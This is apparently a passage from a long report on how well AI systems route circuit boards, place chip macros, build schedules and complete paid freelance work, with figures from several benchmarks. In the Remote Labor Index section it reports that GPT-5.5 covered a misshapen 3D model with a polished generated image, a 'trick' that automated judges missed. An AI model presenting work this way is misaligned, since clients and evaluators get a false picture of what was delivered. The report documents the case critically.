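People could also keep distrusting automatic layout after the reasons for their distrust were gone. The engineer sent the best of his four automatic layouts to a factory, and the finished boards worked perfectly.

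### Why reinforcement learning collapsed on fine grids

By 2019 InstaDeep had built a self-taught router, DeepPCB. The 2017 engineer submitted his board that November and got back a partial route. Some time after ChatGPT's release in 2022, Dave Jones, who runs EEVblog, tried a simple two-layer board, and DeepPCB didn't finish that one either. The autorouter in Altium's software also failed, though it got a little further. InstaDeep replied that a newer, unreleased version had connected everything in seven hours, with 163 vias and some tidying left to do.

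It added that the program learns by trial and error, and that this explained the quality of its first attempts.

These are single boards, but Song and colleagues ran a more controlled test, which shows one way trial-and-error learning can fail in routing. The most direct way to apply the methods of Go to routing is to let a program extend a trace one cell at a time. The program receives a reward for each net it connects and a small penalty for each step.

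The researchers generated single-layer boards 100 mm square, each with five nets of two pads. They trained two programs of this kind, called A2C and Sable, on 10,000 boards at each of several grid sizes. They also trained a program inside KiCad that chose the next point a trace should run to, while KiCad's routing engine worked out the exact line. The table shows clean-pass rates on 128 new boards, using the best of five attempts at each.

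| Cells along each side | A2C | Sable | Learner using KiCad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 46% | 63% |
| 50 | 91% | 88% | 100% |
| 100 | 0% | 73% | 100% |
| 200 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 500 | ran out of memory | 0% | 100% |

A finer grid makes the puzzle easier because each wire takes up less of the board, so all three programs improved as the grid went from 10 to 50 cells. But a finer grid also means that each route takes more steps. The nets needed about 72 mm of wire on average, which is 7 steps on the coarsest grid, 144 on the 200-cell grid and 360 on the finest.

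Long routes are hard to learn because an untrained program moves more or less at random. After 256 random steps, it is typically about 16 steps from the start, the square root of 256. That is far enough to hit a target by luck on a board 10 cells wide, but only 8% of the way across a board 200 cells wide, where the program almost never connects anything and so gets almost no reward to learn from. When it does succeed, it has to work out which of a hundred or more moves led to the success. AlphaGo's developers never had to deal with a board that kept getting finer, because a Go board always has 361 points.

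The results for the 500-cell grid are less informative than they look, because every program was limited to 256 steps per board and an average trace there needed about 360. A program moving one cell at a time could not have finished most boards, even with perfect play. The collapses in performance at 100 and 200 cells are better evidence, since most routes there would have fitted within the limit.

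The program inside KiCad avoided the problem because it made one decision for each stretch of trace, however fine the grid. KiCad's engine helped by keeping the traces legal. But the program didn't depend on KiCad's most powerful aid, a command that completes a connection automatically. Its clean-pass rate on 99 small real boards was 94% without that command and 86% with it, compared with 80% for Freerouting.

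That lead is fragile, and these figures also use the best of five attempts. On a single attempt, the learner with the command got 68%, below Freerouting's 75%, though the version without it still led with 81%. On ten medium-sized boards with up to 100 pads each, Freerouting passed 78% and the learner 45%, again using the best of five. The learner had practised only on generated boards with at most 21 pads, and what it learned did not carry over well to boards several times larger.

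### The dispute over Google's chip layouts

Google applied reinforcement learning to a related problem in chip design. Before wiring a chip, designers have to place its *macros*, which are large blocks such as memory. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Google researchers reported that their program could place macros in under six hours, with results as good as or better than human experts' results. Google later named the method AlphaChip.

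AlphaChip places the macros one at a time on a grid. After placing the last one, it gets a single score, the *proxy cost*, which combines estimates of wire length, density and congestion. Engineers care about the finished chip's speed and power use, but measuring those requires wiring the whole design, which is too slow to do after every practice attempt.

Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and their colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the result and found in 2023 that AlphaChip did not beat older methods. Kahng had written a commentary that *Nature* published alongside the original paper. The journal retracted the commentary in 2023, after new information about Google's methods changed his view.

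In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied for Google's side that the San Diego team had skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip practises on other chip blocks before laying out a new one. They compared this to testing an AlphaGo that had never seen a game of Go. They also objected that the team had used a twentieth as many programs to collect practice data, stopped training too early and tested on outdated chip designs.

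The main positive evidence from Goldie and colleagues was that Google had used AlphaChip layouts in its own AI chips, with 10 in one generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. They add that it would be absurd for Google to weaken a multibillion-dollar project to support a research paper. In a blind test inside the company in 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. They say licence terms prevented Google from publishing the comparison in full.

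*Nature* investigated the paper, let it stand, and published an addendum in September 2024. Google DeepMind released a pre-trained version of the program the same day, according to its article *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. Critics weren't satisfied. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told *Communications of the ACM* that nobody could say the claims were wrong, but Google could have published results on public benchmarks.

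The San Diego team then repeated its study with most of the objections in mind (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, 2023, revised 2025). This time the team used Google's pre-trained version, about ten times as many data-collecting programs, twice the recommended amount of training and newer chip technology. They compared that version with *simulated annealing*, a decades-old method that makes small random changes to a layout, keeping those that improve it and, early on, some that make it worse, so that it doesn't get stuck.

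Across nine test cases, simulated annealing got a better proxy cost than AlphaChip in six and shorter wires in seven. AlphaChip did better in six cases on one measure of timing. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of the six cases that involved large designs. A commercial program produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases. On one design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing used about 900, and the commercial program used fewer than 3.

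Using 30 good layouts, the same study tested whether a better proxy cost, which was the program's goal, went with a better finished chip. On a scale where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated, the proxy cost had a correlation of 0.40 with final wire length and only 0.09 with total timing delays. Among layouts that were already good, a program could improve its proxy cost and hardly change the speed of the chip.

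The dispute is still open. Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful published replication by outsiders as of November 2025, and Google has not published results on the public benchmarks. But Google's chip designs are secret, so outsiders can't test whether AlphaChip does better on those. The San Diego results count heavily against the claim that AlphaChip is better in general, but Google's continued use of it is good evidence that its layouts are at least good enough to manufacture.

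Both sides have conflicts of interest. The chip-design expert Igor Markov criticized Google's paper in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, which analyzes two earlier critical studies. Goldie and colleagues point out that he had co-written one of those studies without saying so, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. The journal has since attached a notice that it is investigating the article's disclosures.

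Some researchers now try to learn the goal instead of writing it down. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that layout quality also depends on things like power delivery and electrical behaviour, and argues for inferring what to reward from experts' layouts.

### Scheduling: the written problem and the unwritten one

A small workshop might have three jobs. Each job goes through machine 1 and then machine 2, and both machines take the jobs in the same order.

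| Job | Hours on machine 1 | Hours on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 1 |

In the order B-A-C, machine 1 finishes B at hour 1, A at hour 4 and C at hour 6. Machine 2 works on B from hour 1 to 5, on A until 7 and on C until 8, so the batch takes 8 hours. In the order C-A-B, the longest job for machine 2 comes last. Machine 2 is idle between hours 3 and 5, starts B at hour 7 and finishes at hour 11.

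Eight hours is the best possible time because machine 2 has 7 hours of work and can't start until machine 1 has finished a job, which takes at least an hour. Scheduling software uses limits like this to rule out huge numbers of orders without trying them, which helps because 20 jobs can go in about 2.4 quintillion orders. For two machines, Selmer Johnson published a shortcut in 1954. Jobs that are quicker on machine 1 than on machine 2 go first, from shortest to longest time on machine 1. The rest follow, from longest to shortest time on machine 2. With three or more machines the problem is NP-hard in general, though software can still solve many cases of practical size.

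Now suppose the material for job B won't arrive until hour 2. If the workshop keeps to B-A-C, machine 1 waits and the batch takes 10 hours. The best order becomes C-B-A, which takes 9. Nothing can reach machine 2 before hour 2, and that machine has 7 hours of work, so no order can finish sooner. Any solver would find this order immediately, but only if someone had entered the delivery time, and getting that time from the supplier may have been the hard part of the job.

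*ISIS* (1984), by Mark Fox and Stephen Smith, describes a Westinghouse turbine-parts factory where schedulers spent 10 to 20% of their time on scheduling itself. They spent the rest on conversations like that phone call, finding out from colleagues what else might affect an order, such as a broken machine, a missing tool or an absent worker. This was one factory over forty years ago, and shared databases now hold some of this information, but the figures show that solving the puzzle can be a small part of the job.

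Research on nurse rostering shows a similar gap. A roster assigns nurses to shifts so that every shift has enough staff and nobody works too many nights in a row. An international competition in 2010 published a set of these problems with every rule written out. In *Integer programming techniques for the nurse rostering problem* (2016), Haroldo Santos and colleagues proved their rosters were the best possible for the vast majority of these problems, and improved some of the best earlier results by up to 15%.

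Deborah Kellogg and Steven Walczak found in *Nurse Scheduling* (2007) that only about 30% of the nurse-scheduling systems described in academic papers had gone into use. One possible reason is missing constraints. A ward manager often knows things that no competition file includes, such as which nurse is caring for a sick parent and which two shouldn't share a night shift. Researchers may also lose interest once they have published, and hospitals may lack money for new software.

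Software has handled scheduling well where organisations do write their rules down. Airlines have used it for decades to assign crews to flights within limits on working hours that regulators and union contracts set out in detail.

### Where the difficulty lies

Both tasks are mathematically hard, and on large, crowded boards that is enough to explain many failures. But people face the same difficulty, and software already handles small boards and fully specified rosters well. Performance collapsed on fine grids because of how researchers had set up the problem, since a learner that drew whole stretches of trace had no trouble with the same boards.

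More of the remaining difficulty came from stating the goal. Board designers distrusted layouts that satisfied every rule they had entered, AlphaChip's score was a poor guide to the speed of a finished chip, and a late delivery changed which schedule was best for the workshop. None of these problems arises in Go, where the rules determine who has won. A faster search would not solve them, because it would only find the best solution to a misstated problem sooner.

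A lack of data makes the goal harder to learn. AlphaGo Zero could generate millions of games, each with a correct result. Programs can also generate practice boards, but those boards don't show what an experienced engineer would have avoided. Companies keep most of their real designs private, and Song and colleagues ended up with 679 usable open-source boards. AlphaChip practised on 20 chip blocks before the tests in the *Nature* paper.

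The small size of the market is the weakest of the usual explanations. One EEVblog contributor thought a good AI autorouter was already possible but nobody would spend $10 million on it, though this was a guess. By 2025 the large design-software companies Cadence, Zuken and Siemens were adding AI to their layout tools. Google had plenty of money and a strong commercial reason to improve chip placement, but its method still did not clearly beat simulated annealing in public tests.

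Programs descended from a Go engine could not route boards partly because they had no way to learn what an engineer wanted except through the score they were given. For a forecaster, this reason matters as much as the failure, because a program that could read a component's data sheet, or ask the engineer which parts were free to move, would not have that handicap.

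## How well do general-purpose models route boards and make schedules now?

General-purpose models can read a data sheet and ask an engineer questions, but in July 2026 they still routed boards worse than free rule-based software. By November, an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 routed 94 of 99 small boards and all ten medium-sized ones without an error, but finished only four of ten large ones. Older evidence on scheduling shows that models did far better when they wrote a program, or had a program check their work, than when they worked out a timetable unaided.

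### Three ways to connect a model to the design software

Song and colleagues tested language models with no special training in routing on the same real boards as their self-taught router. Counting the best of five attempts at each board, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best of the language models, cleanly passing 65% of the 99 small boards, compared with 80% for Freerouting. GPT-5.4 passed none of the ten medium-sized boards, while Freerouting averaged 78% over repeated runs. GPT-5.4 also took almost four minutes per attempt on a small board, while Freerouting took seven seconds.

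Those figures come from the most favourable of three ways of connecting a model to KiCad:

- **Interactive.** The model chooses one operation, such as running a trace to a certain point. KiCad carries it out and returns the updated board, including any broken design rules, before the model chooses again.
- **Plan-and-execute.** The model writes the whole list of operations in advance and KiCad runs it. The model never sees an intermediate result.
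- **Engine-free.** The model writes the position of every piece of copper straight into the board file.

GPT-5.4's results on the small boards depended heavily on the connection:

| Connection | Clean-pass rate | Connections made | Rule violations per board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive | 65% | 91% | 1.3 |
| Plan-and-execute | 19% | 81% | 16.3 |
| Engine-free | 2% | 55% | 34.6 |

Even without feedback, the model made most of the connections, but it broke about 16 rules per board, and breaking one is enough to fail.

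A stronger model's advantage also depended on feedback. GPT-5.4-nano, a much smaller model, passed 30% of the small boards interactively, less than half GPT-5.4's rate. When both had to plan everything in advance, GPT-5.4-nano passed 18% and GPT-5.4 passed 19%.

GPT-5.4 passed 42% on a single interactive attempt. In July 2026 a sceptic could therefore have truthfully reported its score on the same boards as 65%, 42%, 19% or 2%.

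### Designing the whole board

Routing is one of the last stages of designing a circuit board. An engineer first chooses components, draws a *schematic* (a diagram of what connects to what) and decides where each part goes on the board. In several tests from the first half of 2026, models were also poor at these earlier stages.

The least direct of them is *PCB-Bench*, for which Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote thousands of questions about component placement, routing strategy and design rules, some with pictures of boards. They found substantial gaps in how well models reasoned about placement and read professional engineering documents.

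*HWE-Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and Pan, 2026) tested models on designing circuits from scratch. Each of the 300 tasks included a description of what the circuit should do and data sheets for the parts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, passing 78% of the checks on how the parts were connected and 68% of the simulations, but only 8.15% of its designs were correct in every respect.

Those numbers are less contradictory than they look. If a design had to pass ten independent checks and a model passed each one 78% of the time, only about 8% of its designs would pass all ten. The rate of fully correct designs can therefore stay low for a long time and then rise quickly, because small improvements on each check multiply.

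*EDA Bench* (2026) required agents to produce a complete circuit board from a written request, using KiCad. A grading program then simulated how the finished board would behave at its connectors. In May 2026 the best agent, which ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with web access, scored 4.58% and produced a gradable board in 21 of 35 projects. With a lower reasoning setting, the same model produced a gradable board in all 35 but scored only 2.79%. The benchmark caps the score of any board with a serious fault, such as a short circuit, so a board with many correct details can still score very low.

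A month later, Snorkel AI's *Cua-Bench* tested an agent that operated KiCad through the screen, as a person would. The agent completed 4 of 25 schematic tasks. All four were changes to a single component in an existing schematic, and it failed all 16 tasks that required building a schematic from scratch.

On 4 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a video of the model doing a much harder task in KiCad, placing components and routing copper from a schematic. According to Quilter's *Can LLMs Design PCBs?* (2026), the 15-second clip condenses a run of 2 minutes 54 seconds, and OpenAI called the result a "manufacturable PCB".

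OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives no score on any set of circuit boards, so the video is evidence about only one board, which OpenAI picked. "Manufacturable" means that a factory could accept the file, and the announcement doesn't indicate whether the finished board would work. Quilter, which sells a rival layout tool and had reason to play down the result, still considered it the strongest any laboratory had shown for a model operating electronics software.

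Press coverage of the video also cited Astra's score on EEBench, which was 69.3% with a margin of error of ten points, about level with Claude Opus 5. But EEBench doesn't test layout. Its 13 tasks are circuit-design problems that a simulator can check, with 65% of the score for technical performance and 35% for the cost of the parts. The company behind it, atopile, makes software for designing boards in code, aimed at AI agents. The score is also hard to compare with the 8% in *HWE-Bench*, which includes no credit for nearly correct designs and comes from older models.

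Hobbyists' experiences varied. One person told the electronics site Hackaday that three modest boards designed with AI had worked the first time. A contributor to the KiCad forum who uses AI tools rated them "moderately good" at board design but very bad with high-frequency signals. These are individual reports, and people may be more likely to post about a surprising success.

### A planner and an executor

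Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PCBRouteAgent*, returned in November to the boards that Song and colleagues had used. The components were already in place, so the task was only to route them. The agent splits the work between a planner, which decides roughly where traces should go, and an executor, which lays the copper:

1. A conventional algorithm makes the first plan. For each net, it picks the set of connections with the shortest estimated total length. It puts the shortest nets first and gives each connection a rectangular corridor to run through.
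2. The executor tries to make each connection with KiCad's own routing engine. If something is in the way, it goes around the obstacle, pushes other traces aside or starts again from a different pad.
3. When it still can't make a connection, it writes a report on where the trace stopped, what blocked it and where a via would fit.
4. A language model reads the reports along with pictures of the board and exact coordinates. It replies with changes to the plan, such as a different corridor, a layer change somewhere else or a new order.
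5. The executor tries again. The cycle repeats up to a fixed limit.

The language model never draws a trace, and on easy boards the agent doesn't call it. With Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model, the agent made an average of 0.9 calls per small board and 5 per large one. The same model needed 77 calls per small board and 677 per large one when it was connected interactively, as in the July tests.

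These are the clean-pass rates when each system submits one board for scoring:

| System | 99 small boards | 10 medium boards | 10 large boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human designs | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Freerouting | 75% | 64% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4, interactive | 42% | 0% | not reported |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, interactive | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| PCBRouteAgent without a language model | 54% | 0% | 0% |
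| PCBRouteAgent with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 93% | 80% | 10% |
| PCBRouteAgent with Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 100% | 40% |

Haiku connected interactively and the planning software without a language model each passed none of the medium boards. Together they passed eight out of ten, so the credit can't sensibly be divided between them. The choice of model still mattered, because replacing Haiku with the more capable Opus let the system pass two more medium boards and three more large ones.

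Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the language model with a conventional program that revises the plan after a failure. When they removed the model, the software had no way to revise the plan, and a good set of rules might have made up some of the difference.

The small-board result is solid, because 94 successes out of 99 is far above what Freerouting or any earlier learner managed on one attempt. The medium- and large-board results rest on ten boards each. An agent with a true success rate of 75% would pass all ten about 6% of the time, and the lead over Freerouting on large boards is a single board. The medium-board result is also not strictly a first-attempt score, because it includes reruns after the model gave an unusable reply and because a clean-up program repaired awkward angles on every board routed with Opus.

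On the large boards, the agent with Opus made about 95% of the required connections. These boards need 118 connections on average, so it would have finished almost none if the failures had been spread evenly. It finished four of the ten, so the missing connections were all on the other six. On one of those, the executor routed a sensor's power trace before the sensor's clock and data lines. The power trace blocked both lines, and later repairs left it in place. Lee's algorithm can also block a later connection this way, even on a board with only two nets.

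Quilter had warned about this problem in September, arguing that early routing decisions limit all later ones and that language models have no good way to learn about these distant effects. It also argued that once other software handles the physics, the model is left to search through options and turn results into geometry, which Quilter considered the model's weakest skills. The November results count against this second argument. Revising corridors and layer changes is work of this kind, and it raised the number of medium boards finished from none to all.

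A board can also pass the checker cleanly and still contain an electrical mistake. On one medium board, the agent made all 55 connections, including the two data lines of a USB port. Engineers normally run those lines side by side at matching lengths, and in the original design both measured 30.25 mm. The agent sent them along separate paths of 34.03 and 36.49 mm. Its instructions didn't identify the lines as a pair, and the checker didn't test whether they were routed as one. Zhang and colleagues did no electrical tests, so it is unknown whether the port would have worked.

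### Scheduling with and without help

Tests of language models on scheduling vary as much as routing tests do in how much help they give the model. *Natural Plan* (2024), by Zheng, Mishra and colleagues at Google, gave no help. It put several people's calendars into the prompt and asked for a time when everyone could meet. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro found a correct slot in just under half the problems, and models did worse as the problems grew.

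A program that checks answers can greatly improve a model's results, even if it can't solve the problems itself. In *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025), Lee, Fischer and colleagues had Gemini models of the same generation write many candidate plans for problems such as planning a trip or scheduling meetings with friends around a city. A checking program described what was wrong with each plan, and the model combined and revised the better ones. This method solved more than 98% of the problems without a conventional solver. As with KiCad, much of the improvement came from telling the model about its errors while it could still fix them.

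Another option is to train a model on one kind of schedule. In *Starjob* (2025), Abgaryan, Cazenave and Harutyunyan trained a small open model on 130,000 examples of job-shop scheduling, in which each job must visit several machines in its own fixed order. The model then produced shorter schedules than common rules of thumb and an earlier neural network did. By Chollet's standard, a skill that took so much training is weak evidence of generality.

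Professional schedulers often use a solver, and a model can do the same. The model translates a written description into formal constraints, and the solver searches for a schedule that satisfies them. The translation is the weak point. Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns tested it in *CP-Bench* (2025) on a varied collection of combinatorial problems, and the best method got 70% right. A translation error can be hard to notice because the solver will still return a schedule that satisfies the incorrect constraints.

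Models can also write scheduling algorithms. *ALE-Bench* (2025), by Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, draws on programming contests about hard optimisation problems like those in crew scheduling and factory planning. In December 2025 an agent from Sakana AI, the company behind the benchmark, won one of these contests, on production planning, against human programmers.

The best example from real work is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the models then make further changes to the best versions. Google used it to improve the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. If a job uses all of a machine's memory but only half its processors, the other half sit idle because no other job will fit.

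AlphaEvolve produced a short rule for ranking the machines that could take a job. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processing power that the job would use, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score:

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

The last two terms penalise imbalance. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free gives $c = m = 0.5$ and a score of −3. Another with 4 processors and 80 GB free gives $c = 0.5$, $m = 0.1$ and a score of −5.8. The job goes to the first machine, because putting it on the second would leave 72 GB of memory free but only 2 processors.

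In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues reported that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. By May 2025 Google had been using it for more than a year. The company chose it over a rule from reinforcement learning, partly because engineers could read and debug its few lines of code. The savings figure is Google's own, but the company had little reason to keep using a rule that didn't work.

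AlphaEvolve depended on an accurate simulator, which Google could build from records of past jobs, but a hospital ward has nothing like it. All these tests also supplied the constraints in writing or in code, leaving out the conversations that took up most of the working day for the schedulers at Westinghouse's turbine-parts factory. An agent that can read email and send messages could in principle collect what schedulers learn in those conversations. OpenAI lists organising a calendar among the tasks Astra can do, but gives no score for it.

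The early scores are also lower bounds for today's models. Google has replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro several times since 2024, so its result on calendars isn't evidence of what models can't do in December 2026.

### What this means for the sceptical argument

In July 2026, a sceptic could reasonably cite routing as an ordinary professional task that general-purpose models did badly. The models no longer do badly on small and medium two-layer boards with the parts already in place, so their earlier failure is no longer evidence that AI is narrow. Sceptics can still cite large boards, high-speed signals and the design of complete boards, though the full-board tests date from before Astra.

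In September, two months before the new routing results, some contributors to the KiCad forum said that placing the components was the hard part and routing was comparatively easy. So it would be unfair to accuse every sceptic who now points to placement of changing the test. The accusation is fairer against someone who relied on routing until November and then switched to placement.

Human engineers use KiCad's routing engine to keep traces the required distance apart, so the agent's use of the same engine shouldn't count as cheating.

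The custom harness is a better reason for caution. Zhang and colleagues decided how to divide the job, wrote the recovery steps and put a lot of routing advice into the model's instructions. For example, they told it to place a via right beside a pad that is hemmed in on its own layer. Because people built this system for routing, its success is limited evidence of generality. It shows that a general-purpose model can supply the judgment the rest of the software lacked, but not that the model could have organised the work alone or that the same harness would help with a staff schedule.

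An electronics company deciding whether to automate routing needs a system that works, and it can pay engineers to build a harness once and use it on thousands of boards. A forecaster asking how soon AI will be able to do most jobs also needs to know how much human work each new harness takes, and whether models can do that work themselves. Zhang and colleagues reported the computing cost of their tests ($4.77 for 247 boards with Haiku) but not how many hours they spent building the agent.

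## How do AI agents do on broad samples of paid work?

Researchers can avoid relying on hand-picked examples by collecting hundreds of tasks from many occupations and scoring agents on all of them. On one such collection, of 240 freelance projects, the best agent matched a professional on 2.5% in October 2025 and on 41.3% in November 2026. Agents caught up with professionals sooner on shorter tasks that mostly involve research and writing. But none of the agents one research organisation tested met the standard it sets for its own staff.

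### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of the freelance projects in *Remote Labor Index* from the people who had done them. Most of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, or at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. They hired 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and paid an average of $41 for each past project. They received 550 projects, discarded more than half, and added a few dozen from elsewhere.

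Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's finished version. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes some of the ten public projects. In one of the longest, a freelancer spent 60 hours working from photographs to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another, arranging "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments, took 30 hours. The average for all 240 projects was 29 hours and $633, but a few big jobs raise these averages, and the medians are 11.5 hours and $200.

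Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether it passes. To pass, the work must be at least as good as the professional's, and a reasonable client must be willing to accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but some work met every item and still fell short of professional standards. Engineers had the same complaint about autorouters that obeyed every rule they were given.

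The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost all the work failed in 2025. Two judges who each passed a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time, since both would reject nearly everything. A second exercise provides better evidence. Judges compared work by two agents and said which was closer to acceptable, or called it even. They agreed 57% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The researchers also rechecked all the work that passed.

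The collection covers only part of remote work. The final set includes 23 of Upwork's 64 job categories. The researchers left out work that involves dealing with a client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. They also left out work that takes months to assess, and programming with no visible result. Brand and Burnham, of the research group Epoch AI, note that this tilts the set towards design, video and sound. It is hard to say whether the omissions make the test too hard or too easy overall, because current models are good at programming but may not be good at dealing with clients.

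Reviewers for Epoch AI's catalogue of benchmarks rate the Remote Labor Index "Not enough info", meaning they have neither endorsed the test nor called it flawed.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best published score has risen quickly. The last column below shows how many of the 240 projects each rate implies.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
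| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some press reports put the July score at 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the evaluators had results for only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to Fable 5. A score of 16.1% means 35 of them passed. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* both now give 15.8%, which fits 38 passes out of 240. Most likely, the evaluators later finished the other 22 projects and three of them passed.

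The November score comes from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It is almost double the scores of the next-best models in the same comparison. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) lists those models as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, at 21.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 20.8%.

With 240 projects, luck can explain small differences but not this one. If the projects were a random sample from a larger pool of similar work, the usual 95% margin of error for a pass rate $p$ on $n$ projects would be

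$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p = 0.413$ and $n = 240$, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the true rate would probably be between 35% and 47%. In October 2025, by contrast, Manus had passed six projects, Grok 4 five and GPT-5 four, and those differences were too small to rank them.

At that stage, the side-by-side comparisons were more useful than the pass rate for tracking progress. Mazeika and colleagues turned them into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411, so judges would prefer Manus's work about 64% of the time. Newer models generally rated higher than older ones, even though almost none of their work was good enough to sell.

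The evaluators also changed the conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, agents in the first tests had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours and supplied more than 30 professional applications. It had also added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. It had raised the spending limit from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

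Better conditions probably account for some of the rise, but not most of it. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longer time limit and the extra software but passed only 3.75% of projects. In July, Opus 4.8 had a smaller budget than Fable 5 but otherwise much the same conditions, and it passed about half as many projects.

The score has doubled roughly every three months, but that can't go on for long because two more doublings would take it past 100%. As Hinchcliffe points out, the trend is not a forecast of job losses, because the projects are a restricted selection and a job involves more than a series of projects.

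People keep citing old scores after they are out of date. On 8 November 2026, a reader of Epoch AI's newsletter cited 2.5% as the best agent's result on the Remote Labor Index. That figure had been out of date for months, and Anthropic published the 41.3% result the next day.

### Which projects failed

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults that judges described in about 400 evaluations from 2025. One piece of work could have several.

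| Fault | Share of AI work affected |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistent from one file to another | 14.8% |

A person would notice some of the faults at a glance. An agent might deliver eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, or show a house whose appearance changed between views. Other agents drew floor plans that did not match the client's sketch.

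The researchers thought many of these failures happened because agents couldn't check their own work and fix mistakes. The problem was worst when checking meant looking at a building from several sides or playing a game to see whether it worked. The one-hour limit may also have caused some of the unfinished work.

Agents succeeded mostly at sound and image work, such as separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment or designing a logo. They also did well at writing reports, collecting data from websites and coding interactive charts. They tended to pass the cheaper projects. The six that Manus passed were worth a total of $1,720, about $290 each, which is less than half the average.

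By July 2026 the faults were less obvious. In one project, a client wanted a new 3D model and pictures of an engagement ring, with its rectangular stone replaced by a pointed oval one. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. In another, GPT-5.5 had to turn a floor plan and photographs into a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. It produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface detail. The Center for AI Safety judged that a client would not accept even Fable 5's version.

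A judge has to open the 3D file to catch that trick, and AI judges often don't. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its average matched human verdicts on older models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help track progress, but it can't measure how much of the work is good enough.

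In July, AI success rates were flat or slightly higher on projects that had taken the professional longer, so the common practice of measuring AI by the length of task it can complete does not work here. The models still could not do some things that a skilled person does quickly, such as writing down music by ear or testing a fast-moving game. They could finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours.

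### Why models matched professionals on GDPval first

The same models got very different results on OpenAI's GDPval. It covers 44 occupations whose work happens largely on a computer, drawn from the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals in each occupation wrote 30 tasks, for a total of 1,320. One task is to prepare a quote for a customer of a medical-equipment maker, using a price spreadsheet and international health standards that the agent has to find online. Another is to answer a government employee's question about a retirement savings plan.

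Experts in the occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of these comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%, so it had passed the professionals' level on these tasks.

The standard version of GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of the time on GDPval at its highest effort setting, but scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index at medium effort. In the same winter, people could have cited these two large samples of professional work to support opposite conclusions about the same model.

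The scoring doesn't explain the gap, because both tests compare AI with a professional and both count a tie as a success. The work itself differs more:

- **Type of output.** GDPval tasks mostly end in a document, a spreadsheet or an email. Remote Labor Index projects often end in a video, a recording or a 3D model, and models are weaker at these than at text.
- **Length.** The average GDPval task takes a professional about seven hours, against 29 for the freelance projects. Longer projects have more parts that can go wrong, although the July results suggest that length matters less than the type of work.
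- **Software.** A model can write a report or build a spreadsheet with code. To edit a film or check a building design, it usually has to operate specialised programs, and the early Remote Labor Index tests did not supply good ones.

Mazeika and colleagues similarly say that GDPval tests AI on kinds of task that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration, but doesn't show whether AI can carry out a whole project.

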